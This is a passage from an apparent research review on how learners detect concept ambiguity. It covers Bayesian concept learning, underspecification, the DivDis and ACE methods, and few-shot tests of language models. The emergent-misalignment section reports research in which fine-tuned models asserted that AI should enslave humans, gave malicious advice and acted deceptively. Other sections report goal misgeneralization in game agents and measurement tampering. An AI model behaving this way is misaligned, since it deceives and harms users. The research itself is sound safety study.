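*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) illustrates this with pictures of Rubin's vase, which people can see as either a vase or two faces. A classifier's average prediction may be one half because each picture is evenly ambiguous, or because the set mixes clear vases and clear faces that the classifier hasn't yet learned to tell apart. Two labels for each picture distinguish these possibilities. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that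 if a model meets a suitable calibration condition, its estimate of label noise is correct on average across all cases that get the same prediction.

An advantage of this kind of check is that it doesn't require an explicit list of hypotheses. But it does require pairs of labels for the relevant kind of case, and the one-country training set contains no cases from abroad. The labelers must also share a concept. If one thinks that only compatriots count and the other thinks that everyone does, they will disagree about the nurse, and the model will treat their difference in values as noise.

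Taylor and colleagues suggest another way to do without competing hypotheses, in which a system could keep a single joint distribution over the answers to all possible questions. Such a system might give a recovery in Kenya and a recovery in Peru each a 50% chance of being "good", but expect the two answers to match. One answer would then settle the other, which is a sign that the system's doubt concerns something general. If the two cases were merely noisy, the answer to one would not help predict the answer to the other. Taylor and colleagues add that reasoning with a full joint distribution would be intractable, so a real system would need good approximations.

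### Ignorance and stakes

A learner's complete ignorance is also worth reporting, but the information measure scores it lower than a split between two confident hypotheses. Suppose a learner has no idea how likely a labeler is to call an unfamiliar outcome good, and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The measure gives this learner only 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for the learner torn between two definite answers about the nurse. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider this a serious flaw, because they think a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing.

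The flaw matters less for detecting ambiguity, because ambiguity is a conflict between plausible concepts and the measure responds strongly to conflict. But a learner that asks only when the measure is high might act without asking when it knows almost nothing. Wimmer and colleagues also note that the noise estimate is only the learner's current best guess, and that ignorance about the right probabilities distorts it.

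Bickford Smith and colleagues propose basing the measure on the decision the learner has to make, which the measures above leave out. The learner picks the action with the lowest expected loss, and that expected loss is its uncertainty. Depending on the decision, this can yield a familiar measure such as variance or entropy, so the learner doesn't have to choose one arbitrarily.

Suppose the learner is considering a plan that would benefit the home country by 1 unit but do a net harm of 1,000 units if people abroad count. Holding off loses the 1-unit benefit only if the narrow hypothesis is right.

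| Probability of the narrow hypothesis | Best choice | Expected loss | Posterior entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | hold off | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.94 | hold off | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 0.9999 | go ahead | 0.10 | 0.0015 |

A reliable answer from the labeler would reduce the expected loss to zero, so the expected loss is also what an answer is worth. The learner in the second row is much less undecided than the one in the first, as measured by entropy, but an answer is worth nearly twice as much to it because it is probably giving up a real benefit by holding off. In the last row, the entropy is almost zero, but an answer is still worth a tenth of the plan's whole benefit.

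This calculation still relies on the learner's own probabilities. As Bickford Smith and colleagues stress, the best action given a learner's beliefs can still be a bad one in reality. If the learner in the last row had allowed a 10% chance that the labeler saw only home cases, it would have given the broad hypothesis a 9% probability after ten examples and held off from acting.

### Where hypotheses about values could come from

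Open-ended values don't come with a list of hypotheses. Tenenbaum could write one out for the number game, but nobody can do that for everything a person might mean by a good outcome. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, had a language model suggest the hypotheses. The method has four steps:

1. A language model sees the examples and proposes descriptions of the concept in English, such as "powers of two".
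2. A language model translates each description into a short computer program that sorts cases into those that belong and those that don't.
3. Bayes' rule gives each description a posterior.
4. Hypothesis averaging turns the posteriors into predictions about new cases.

In the number game, 50 to 100 proposals were enough to match human judgments closely, though the human data were averages over only eight people. Ellis then used data from 1,596 people who tried to learn 112 logical concepts about colored shapes, such as being blue and the largest shape in a group. With 100 proposals for each batch of examples, the system accounted for 81% of the variation in people's responses. GPT-4 on its own did much worse. A conventional Bayesian program did slightly worse than Ellis's system, even though it searched about a billion candidates built from 28 logical ingredients.

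Ellis tested two further concepts, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color", on 16 new participants. Both the participants and the system learned them quickly. The conventional program couldn't learn either, because no combination of its fixed ingredients expressed them. The designer hadn't thought of such concepts when choosing the ingredients, much as someone assembling examples of happy humans wouldn't think of animatronic figures.

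Ellis also fitted the prior to human judgments, which may help with ranking neglected dimensions. A prior trained on how people generalize could give "good outcomes on windy days" very little weight without anyone writing a rule against it. The fit mattered most for the logical concepts, where the untuned prior was highly sensitive to how a description was worded. A learner with such a prior could dismiss a serious rival just because its description was clumsy.

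The number-game version of the system assumes strong sampling but allows some chance that each example came from the full range of numbers. If that chance is small, the system would become overconfident about the one-country examples almost as quickly as the learner in the first row of the sampling table.

The method has two more weaknesses as a detector of ambiguity. First, a hypothesis the language model never proposes gets no weight. If the model has a 2% chance of suggesting "all people count" on each try, 100 tries will miss it 13% of the time. Missing an occasional hypothesis has little effect on average predictions, but the learner can't detect an ambiguity if the language model proposes only one side of it. Stronger language models would presumably make better proposals, though they could miss the same hypotheses as the people whose writing they learned from.

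The other weakness is in the translation step. "The people of this country" could mean its citizens or its residents, and the program has to encode one meaning or the other. Ellis acknowledges that natural language is often imprecise and that translating it into code postpones the problem. For a value concept, the translation could hide the kind of question the learner ought to ask. Ellis also limits the method to abstract, symbolic concepts and isn't sure it can scale to complex systems of rules.

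The 2026 Battleship study used Bayesian calculations to improve the questions that language models ask. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, looks for hypotheses in the structure of values. People care about far more than they can show through their actions, so a machine has to predict most of their values from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx argues that this is possible because human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others. A machine could then infer values from other values as well as from behavior. For example, if the labeler values the farmer's recovery because illness is painful, the same reason applies to the nurse abroad. The learner would then have reason to take the broad hypothesis seriously, even though no example pointed to it.

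### Is this the same problem as learning a concept?

The mathematics partly supports Sotala's view that identifying ambiguities is part of concept learning. A Bayesian concept learner already has a posterior over concepts, and a short calculation from it finds the cases on which plausible concepts conflict. The same model that predicts how far people will extend the word "fep" can also be used to generate questions about what the word covers.

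A learner that only has to predict labels for home cases can drop the broad hypothesis and keep a perfect score, because both hypotheses get every home case right. But it would then lose the ability to notice that anything was unclear. Strong sampling helps a concept learner settle quickly, which is useful in word learning, where a wrong guess is easy to correct. A system about to carry out the plan in the previous example can't assume that its mistakes will be easy to correct.

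Yudkowsky distinguishes refining one concept's boundary from noticing a second plausible concept in his discussion of *inductive ambiguity*, which also counts against treating the two problems as one. Extending the one-country example shows why. Suppose the learner has seen three examples under strong sampling, so the narrow hypothesis has a probability of 94%. Suppose also that this hypothesis has two equally likely versions, one for citizens and one for residents. The learner can ask about a foreigner who lives in the home country or about someone who lives abroad.

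| Question | Information about all three hypotheses (bits) | Information about narrow versus broad (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner living in the home country | 0.997 | 0.06 |
| A person living abroad | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A learner that maximizes information will ask about the foreign resident first, because the two possible answers are almost equally likely. That uncertainty is real, but it is mostly about the details of the idea the learner already favors. In this case, its next question would be about the person abroad. If there were hundreds of such details about expatriates, dual nationals and seasonal workers, it might take much longer to reach that question, like the system in Soares's example that spends its first week on wind patterns.

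Houlsby and colleagues show how to calculate the right-hand column. They divide the unknowns into parameters of interest and nuisance parameters, and average over the nuisance parameters before measuring the information. Treating the difference between citizens and residents as a nuisance parameter makes the person abroad a much better case to ask about.

The designer has to decide which differences are nuisances, because the formula doesn't determine this. In the tank example this is easy, since nobody cares exactly how bright a bright photograph must be. It is harder when the concept is about who counts. The difference between citizens and residents matters to a foreign resident, even though it looks minor next to the difference between one country and the world.

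## Can trained neural networks find the other concepts that fit their data?

Measures of doubt compare hypotheses, but a trained neural network contains only one, a function from cases to verdicts. Training starts from random internal settings, called weights, and gradually adjusts them until the network's verdicts match the labels. It does not record the other functions that would have matched the labels equally well.

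The probability attached to each verdict depends only on where the case falls under the one function the network has learned, though people often read the probability as confidence. A tank classifier that has learned to use brightness will give a dark photograph of a tank a near-zero probability of showing a tank, because the photograph is clearly dark. The information measure can't help either, because with a single hypothesis, all of the uncertainty counts as label noise and the measure is zero for every case.

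In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman turned the tank legend into a real experiment. They collected photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, then used them to fine-tune an image network that had already been trained on other data. The network separated the training photographs perfectly. On new photographs, where brightness predicted tanks less reliably, it ranked many empty forests among the likely tanks.

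The blog post *Ambiguity Detection* points out that a two-way classifier like this labels every possible input, however strange, because its boundary divides the whole input space in two. The post proposes penalizing a classifier for the share of that space to which it assigns a definite label, so that it marks most of the space as "unknown". A dark tank might then be marked unknown, but so might a happy person on the Moon. The post reports no experiments, and measuring the share exactly is intractable for color images.

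### Why training again may not help

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) made "underspecification" a common name for the problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These predictors can behave differently in deployment, even if only the random seed differed in training, yet engineers often treat them as interchangeable.

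This suggests a simple way to detect ambiguity, which is to train an ensemble (several networks with different random starting points) and look for cases on which the networks disagree. This will catch some ambiguities, but it fails when one concept is much easier to learn than the others that fit the data, because every network is likely to learn the easy one.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. They trained only on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, so the bird and the background fitted the labels equally well. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. An ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, worse than guessing. Using new labels to choose between the two networks raised this only to 36.0%.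 New labels are of little use for choosing between networks if both rely on the background.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The same problem affects systems that learn to act by trial and error. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, which earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

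Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The reward was correct throughout training, but the agent could earn it equally well by trying to get the coin or by going to the right.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that it was also enough to vary the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level. Both fixes are easy, but an engineer would have to know that the coin's position was the feature that needed to vary.

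In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Even a person couldn't tell from the training data whether the goal was to reach lines or yellow things, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer cared about lines.

The researchers also found that the part of a CoinRun agent that chooses actions had learned a direction as a substitute for the coin, while the part that predicts rewards had learned a location. So one agent can contain two interpretations of its training data without any mechanism that compares them.

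### Training predictors to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, makes training look for a rival concept. It uses one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which gives its own verdict on every case. Besides the labeled examples, it needs a collection of unlabeled cases from the setting where the system will work. The method has four steps:

1. Every head learns to match the labels.
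2. At the same time, training pushes the heads toward verdicts on the unlabeled cases that are statistically independent of one another.
3. The learner finds the unlabeled cases on which the heads differ most, and asks a person to label them.
4. It keeps the head that gets the most of these labels right.

The first two steps minimize this loss:

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

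Here fᵢ is a head, and L(fᵢ) is its average error on the labeled examples, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right label. I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' verdicts on the unlabeled cases, or how much one verdict reveals about the other. The last term compares a head's mix of verdicts with the mix the designer expects, p(y). Without it, a head could be independent of the others by calling every unlabeled picture "tank". The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

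Rewarding two heads for being independent is different from rewarding them for disagreeing. A head that always disagrees with the brightness head on the unlabeled pictures still relies on brightness, and its outputs perfectly predict the other head's. The table shows the mutual information for three pairs of heads on two collections of unlabeled pictures. Each collection has equal numbers of tank and empty-woods pictures.

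| What the two heads detect | Half the pictures are dark tanks or bright woods | A tenth are |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and brightness | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Brightness and its opposite | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Brightness and tanks | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

In the first collection, the two concepts people would recognize have the lowest possible mutual information. On Waterbirds, DivDis raised accuracy on the worst combination to 82.4%. With four labels from the new setting, it outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. In another test, each example combined a handwritten digit with a picture of a car or truck, and the two always matched in training. DivDis scored over 75% on examples where they didn't match, while existing methods did no better than guessing. One label was enough to pick the better head.

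A person can sometimes choose between the heads without labeling new examples, by looking at which parts of a picture each one relies on. Lee and colleagues mapped this for a training picture and found that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

DivDis did less well on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, when the misleading feature was strongly but not perfectly linked to the label. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55%. An older method reached 81% when tuned with labels for the misleading feature, but 41% when tuned without them.

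The last column of the table shows a more general weakness. If only a tenth of the unlabeled pictures separate tanks from brightness, the right pair of heads still has 0.53 bits of mutual information, and training may produce a less natural pair that has less. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced D-BAT, which instead trains networks in sequence and penalizes each new one for agreeing with the earlier ones on any unlabeled case. D-BAT works best if the concepts disagree about every unlabeled case.

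Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed both patterns in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabeled data moved away from the mixture that suited a method. It fell by up to 20 points when they used the second-best combination of network design and pretraining instead of the best. They could choose unlabeled data that made one design succeed and another perform no better than chance, then reverse the result with different data. Training more than two predictors brought no meaningful improvement, so an engineer can't make up for a poor choice of data or network by adding more of them.

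### Armstrong's happy faces

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, came to the same problem while thinking about values. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explains that the concepts behind a system's goals can break down as its picture of the world changes. Concept extrapolation means extending those concepts sensibly to the new picture.

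Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* tests a small version of this. In the labeled pictures, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabeled pictures also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". The learner has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. It can then show a person one conflicting picture and ask which label is right. The answer determines how to classify all such pictures.

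The mix rate is the share of unlabeled pictures in which the face and the word conflict. At a mix rate of 10%, Aligned AI's method reached 92.5% accuracy. DivDis tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50%. Two identical classifiers that both read the words would average 75% accuracy, so only scores above that count as progress. A commenter asked how to stop people from cropping the pictures to separate the face from the word. Aligned AI considers that cheating, but another commenter would prefer a safety product that included such knowledge. In the hard practical cases, nobody knows where to crop.

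Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a method called ACE that makes the mix rate an explicit setting. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabeled pictures and the designer assumes that at least 10% separate the concepts. At each step, ACE finds the 50 pictures that the first head is most inclined to call "no" and the second "yes", and the 50 with the opposite pattern. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently about those pictures. For two heads, the loss on the unlabeled cases is

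(1/k) Σ [ℓ(0 | x, f₁) + ℓ(1 | x, f₂)] + (1/k) Σ [ℓ(1 | x, f₁) + ℓ(0 | x, f₂)]

Each sum runs over its own k pictures, 50 in this example, and ℓ is the negative log of the probability that a head gives the stated verdict. The remaining 900 pictures don't enter the loss, so the heads can agree on them.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of images or text. When set to 10%, ACE did best at a true mix rate of 10%. When set to 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% or more but poorly at lower rates, presumably because it forced the heads to disagree about cases that both concepts treat alike. A designer can use changes in the loss on held-out data to help estimate the mix rate without new labels.

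### Two rewards that agree until the coin moves

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied an earlier version of ACE to an agent's reward. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right, then explored 50 levels without rewards where the coin was elsewhere. ACE produced two reward functions that agreed on the training levels. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person looked at a picture of what each function rewarded and picked the second.

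| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, using the average of the two rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose one reward | 71.70% |

A single answer improved performance by about 13 percentage points over standard training. Averaging the two rewards gave half that improvement without any answer, because an agent can often get the coin and still reach the end. Armstrong and colleagues don't report a score for an agent trained on these levels with the true reward, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures come from poor play and how many from a poorly learned reward.

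The experiment is a small-scale version of a problem with reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Two reward models could agree on every answer people have rated but disagree on the unusual answers that training then favors. In an early test closer to this problem, Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to detecting measurement tampering, where the measurements of a task can look good even though the task failed. ACE was competitive with existing methods without using the untrusted measurements.

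### What the unlabeled cases decide

All of these methods depend on unlabeled cases to which the concepts would give different labels. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes pictures of two 0s, one above the other, labeled "zero", and pictures of two 1s arranged the same way, labeled "one". People see two features that fit these labels, the upper digit and the lower digit, but the upper left curve of a 0 would also fit, as would many other fragments. Unlabeled pictures of a 0 above a 1 make it useful to distinguish the two whole digits. Pictures with half-digits would make it useful to distinguish other features.

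This gives a network a way to choose among the huge number of functions that fit its labels. It also rules out most "grue"-like concepts, which suddenly reverse for no reason. Armstrong would ignore such a concept unless a person's behavior showed some sign of the reversal.

But for the happy humans in Soares's example, the unlabeled data would have to include animatronic figures, and a system might first encounter one by building it. In the long term, Aligned AI aims for a method that can work from one image, possibly one the system has only predicted. Armstrong also strongly believes, but hasn't proved, that a system trained on videos of happy people could find "people are happy" as well as "there are videos of happy people", since a good model of the world already contains people.

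Other researchers use disagreement between models as a warning sign or search for it in different ways. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains classifiers to keep fitting the old data while disagreeing with an existing classifier's predictions on the new data. If they can easily do both, the labels left the new cases open. *DIVERSE* adds adjustable layers to a finished image network and, without retraining it, searches for settings that preserve its accuracy but change its individual predictions. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) keeps several versions of a network while it adapts to unlabeled data after deployment. Of the methods tested for keeping the versions different, one based on gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, did best on tests that included Waterbirds. However, networks that make different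 predictions may still have learned the same concept, as when two digit classifiers disagree only about a few blurry images.

### When a language model learns the broad concept

A more worrying case of two concepts fitting the same data comes from language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. According to the abstract, which Willison (2025) quotes, it asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

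The training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and the model came closer to learning the second. In Nichols's experiments, by contrast, people who saw only violations of one narrow kind inferred a narrow rule. The size principle would favor the narrow concept here too, because thousands of examples would be very unlikely to all involve code if the concept applied to everything.

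But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't take this coincidence into account. It scores how probable the model makes each answer given the question, but not how probable the question was. Both concepts predict the same insecure answer to a request for code, so the examples don't favor either. This is weak sampling, and which concept the model learns then depends on what it learned earlier and what is easiest to learn in training.

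The forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* studies which concept a model learns from examples of bad medical advice. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, a model gave bad medical advice and also misaligned answers on many other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach it to give bad advice only on medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work, but adding a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on other subjects did.

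| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | about 60% | about 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to 12 parts good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with the penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

Training could therefore find the narrow concept, but when the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model returned to the broad one. The broad solution fitted the training data better, needed a smaller change to the weights, and lost less accuracy when they added random noise. If the penalty was too weak, a model could appear to have learned only the narrow concept, but the misalignment came back when they scaled up the change from fine-tuning.

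It seems odd that a concept covering everything should fit medical examples better than one about medicine. One explanation, from the discussion under the post, is that a narrow model has to recognize medical questions first, and training penalizes its rare misses heavily. For example, it might give the expected bad answer a probability of 95% on 98 questions out of 100, but only 0.1% on the two it fails to recognize as medical, for an average loss of 0.19. A model that gives bad advice on everything, and gives the expected answer a probability of 90% each time, has a loss of only 0.11, even though its average probability is lower. The researchers regard this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why bad medical advice and admiration for dictators belong to one concept.

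Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule in search of other solutions, but found none that kept the model better aligned in general while fitting the narrow data equally well. As with ensembles, changing how training runs didn't find the rival solution, but adding an explicit penalty did. The penalized and unpenalized models could serve as the two heads in DivDis. They agree on medical questions but disagree on others, such as financial ones, so a person could compare one financial answer from each and pick the one that was intended.

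Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but answer length was another feature confounded with the labels. When the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again go back and forth between good and bad behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad generalization as an open question and reports that measured rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. These results cast doubt on the exact percentages more than on the existence of a broad solution.

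The same tendency might also be useful. Training on narrow good behavior may produce broader good behavior, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors.

### Changing what the data are evidence for

Examples of insecure code have a much weaker effect when the request explains that the code is for teaching. The answers still contain flaws, but the flaws no longer suggest malice. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tune on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when they use the model.

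In the simplest test, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in three ways on the same answers, all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training examples began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. In Bayesian terms, the instruction explains away the Spanish, so the Spanish is no longer evidence about how the model should answer without the instruction.

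The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three sets of data, while the models still learned the narrow behavior. One set contained insecure code, another contained examples of cheating on tasks, and the third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes are harmless, and a person checking the data for dangerous content would probably have passed them, but training on them also produced some misalignment.

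The meaning of the instruction matters. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one that left out the errors didn't. In another experiment, researchers first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and the instruction "You are Bob." then kept it from learning Spanish. This worked less well for a character called Alice who used capitals.

Inoculation also has side effects. The instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn to write in capitals less thoroughly. Inoculated models still gave rare misaligned answers, and certain other instructions made such answers more likely. Tan and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on example answers, not reinforcement learning. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods of preventing unwanted generalization with limited alignment data, and found a consistent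 trade-off.

Inoculation can resolve an ambiguity only after someone has noticed it. The designer has to know that the examples could teach the model to write in Spanish as well as in capital letters, and which of the two to keep. The instruction then resolves the ambiguity, as a labeler's answer to a query would.

### Screening data before training

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can give an earlier warning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a trait such as malice corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. Engineers can find this direction automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. They can then measure how strongly training examples point along it and flag the data before fine-tuning. They can also watch for a shift while the model reads a prompt, before it writes anything.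 If they add the vector during training, the model doesn't have to move in that direction itself, much as with an inoculating instruction.

Zhang and colleagues' results support the idea that some warning signs exist before fine-tuning. A model's internal activity on test questions at that stage could predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterward.

A screen like this could catch the unpopular tastes that a human reader would let through. But it tests for one trait at a time, which an engineer has to name. The ten good outcomes from a single country would score low for malice, but a model might still learn from them to ignore everyone abroad. An engineer could look for a direction that corresponds to "only our people count", but only after realizing that the examples leave open whether people abroad count.

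## Do language models notice when the examples they are shown are ambiguous?

A language model can also learn a concept without any change to its weights. Someone puts a few labeled examples in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, and the model applies whatever pattern it finds to the next case. Its training text covers tanks, weather and most other things a labeler might have in mind, so the right concept is probably among those it could apply, which gives it an advantage over the tank classifier. But it still has to recognize that more than one concept fits the examples, and then indicate that they don't settle which one the labeler meant.

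### Numbers and cities

The number game is a convenient test because psychologists have already collected many human answers to it. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) gave it to five models, including GPT-4o, in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*. They compared the models' answers with those of 606 people, keeping only the 146 sets of numbers that fitted at least two of 33 candidate concepts. They also built a version with 181 sets of cities. Frankfurt and Marseille, for example, are both in Europe, but they are also in developed countries and in the northern hemisphere.

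The researchers asked the models whether each new number or city belonged with the examples, then checked which concept best matched all the yes-or-no answers together. A learner that follows the size principle should match the narrowest concept, and more closely as it sees more examples.

With a plain prompt, most models came no closer to this than random answers did. Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of the numbers, while people accepted 24%. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. It scored 0.98 out of 1 when the researchers asked directly about properties of numbers, such as whether 2 is even, so a lack of that knowledge can't explain its weak results.

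Padmanabhan and colleagues then tried a prompt that listed the candidate concepts as properties of every example and of the number in question (for example, that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2). With this prompt, GPT-4o's answers in the number game closely followed the human pattern. GPT-4o also improved with a prompt that contained two worked examples of naming a shared property before answering. The other models were less consistent. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B responded to the list of properties more in the city game than in the number game, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern.

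The researchers conclude that models can favor the narrower concept once they have the candidates. But a model could produce the same result by comparing lists of properties, without weighing any concepts. The numbers 16 and 32 are both even, multiples of 4, multiples of 8 and powers of 2. A model that accepts only numbers with all four properties will accept four of the seven powers of 2. If 2 is added, the examples share only "even" and "power of 2", and the model will accept six of the seven, so its answers come closer to the narrowest concept with each example. The prompt also supplies the candidate concepts, and finding them is the hardest part of the task, since nobody would think to list "is a real human and not a machine" among the properties of a happy person.

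### Keeping one hypothesis

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, looked more closely at one model, OpenAI's o1-mini. They showed it 255 sets of one to four numbers and asked about every number from 1 to 100, ten times each. They compared its answers and people's answers with those of a Bayesian model that divides its prior equally between mathematical rules and intervals. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the average divergence from the Bayesian model was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini.

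They then altered the Bayesian model to find out which version came closest to each.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over hypotheses, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Averages over hypotheses, settings fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Averages over hypotheses, but ignores their size | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Keeps only the hypothesis with the highest posterior | 0.60 | 0.50 |
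| Keeps only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The versions that keep one hypothesis were by far the worst match for people, but one of them was the best match for o1-mini. Ignoring the size principle made little difference to the match with people, which counts somewhat against the theory that people rely on it.

A learner that keeps only its best hypothesis can't report ambiguity, because it discards the other hypotheses that could explain the examples. In the two-hypothesis version of the number game, such a learner would reject 10 just as confidently after seeing only 16, when "even numbers" is still a plausible alternative, as after seeing both 16 and 4.

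The evidence that o1-mini works this way is weaker than it looks from the last row of the table. Keeping only the hypothesis with the highest posterior matched its answers no better than averaging with fitted settings (0.50 versus 0.49). The highest-likelihood version did better largely because of sets with a single example. After seeing only 15, o1-mini accepted hardly anything except 15. The hypothesis space includes intervals that contain just one number, so the hypothesis with the highest likelihood is "only 15". But o1-mini may simply have treated the single example as a complete list. With four examples, it was about as close to the standard Bayesian model as people were.

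A model that uses only one hypothesis per answer might still show uncertainty across many runs. If it sampled each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability, its answers would vary most where it was most uncertain. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, tested whether models sample this way. They told a model how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips. They then used the prediction to simulate ten more flips and repeated the process many times.

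A model that only scales up the counts it is shown, from 7 heads in 10 flips to 70 in 100, eventually gets stuck at all heads or all tails. Its chance of ending at all heads equals the share of heads it started with. A model that samples from a posterior should reach the same spread of predictions from any reasonable starting point. GPT-4o-mini scaled up the counts, even with a setting that normally makes answers vary. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B didn't depend on the starting point. When the models predicted how long a man of a given age would live, the starting point made no difference for any of them. Repeated runs may therefore show a model's uncertainty on one task but not on another, and results from o1-mini can't be assumed to hold for language models in general.

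All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, includes a number game result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only 2 of 11 people thought 41 was likely to fit. Each model answered ten times, and all 30 answers accepted 41 on the grounds that every number was odd. "Numbers in the teens and thirties" is also a sensible guess, but none of the answers mentioned it. The researchers deliberately selected cases where models differed sharply from people, so this result shows that newer models can still commit to the first compact rule that fits, but not how often they do.

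### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

Yes-or-no questions can hide a model's doubt, since a model may answer "yes" every time whether it is 55% or 99% sure. The same limitation affects AmbiBench, an early benchmark that Tamkin, Handa and colleagues built to study how models handle unclear tasks (*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, 2022). It uses sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. Only one of these features determines whether the correct label is X or Y, and the model has to infer which one from the labeled examples.

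People and models labeled 20 sentences in a row and were told the right answer after each one. If the two features vary independently, every sentence after the first has a 50% chance of distinguishing them, so only about 6% of sequences remain ambiguous after five sentences. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, but both did worse than an ideal learner, which guesses until the labels resolve the ambiguity and then makes no mistakes.

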